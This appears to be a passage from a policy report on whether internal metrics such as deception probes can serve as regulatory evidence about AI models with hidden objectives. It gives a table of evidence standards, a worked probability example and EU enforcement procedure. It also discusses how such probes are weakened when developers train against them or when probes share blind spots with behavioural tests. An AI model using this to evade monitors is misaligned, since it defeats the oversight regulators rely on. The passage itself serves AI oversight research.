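| Decision it informs | What people examine next | How much confidence to add to other evidence | Whether a claim is true |
| Property | A working description | A labelling rule that others can apply | An agreed definition and reference |
| Validation | Finds more problems per hour than random checks | Error rates on known cases in the same model version | Known sensitivity to naturally occurring cases |
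| Uncertainty | A workable number of false alarms | An interval that covers the choice of test set | A full uncertainty budget and a decision rule |
| Outside check | Samples of what the metric didn't flag | Another laboratory recomputes the result from stored text | Several laboratories agree using their own methods |
| Protection against gaming | Occasional random reviews | A record of whether the developer trained against the metric | Secret probes and test cases |

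A poor metric can be acceptable for screening because a person reads the flagged conversation before anyone acts on it. Anthropic already monitors training transcripts this way. The main danger is that reviewers stop reading what the metric doesn't flag, so they should keep reading a random sample of it. An authority could use a probe in the same way, for example to decide which model to evaluate under Article 92.

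To use a reading as corroboration, a regulator has to know how much it should change the estimated risk. Suppose a probe raises an alarm in 80 per cent of models with a hidden objective and 20 per cent of models without one. A clean reading then cuts the odds of a hidden objective to a quarter of what they were, so a regulator who estimated the probability at one in 50 should lower it to about one in 200. The two percentages have to come from models that resemble the one under test and whose objectives are known. If the developer has trained against the probe, or if the probe fails in the same cases as the behavioural tests, the clean reading may add almost nothing. The file should also show that substituting readings from another model would change the verdict.

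How much weight a regulator can give a measurement also depends on the consequences for the developer. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, require only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Before the Commission can impose a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and outside technical experts can examine the file on its behalf. Those experts would ask for the probe's false alarm rate. An alarm backed by suspicious logs might therefore justify an interim measure but not a fine.

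If an internal metric is the only evidence for a claim, it has to establish the whole claim. Robustness proofs for small classifiers can do this for one narrow claim, but no comparable proof exists for deception probes. Until researchers know how often a probe misses objectives that arose by accident in training, a regulator shouldn't accept a negative result as the only evidence that a model has no such objectives.
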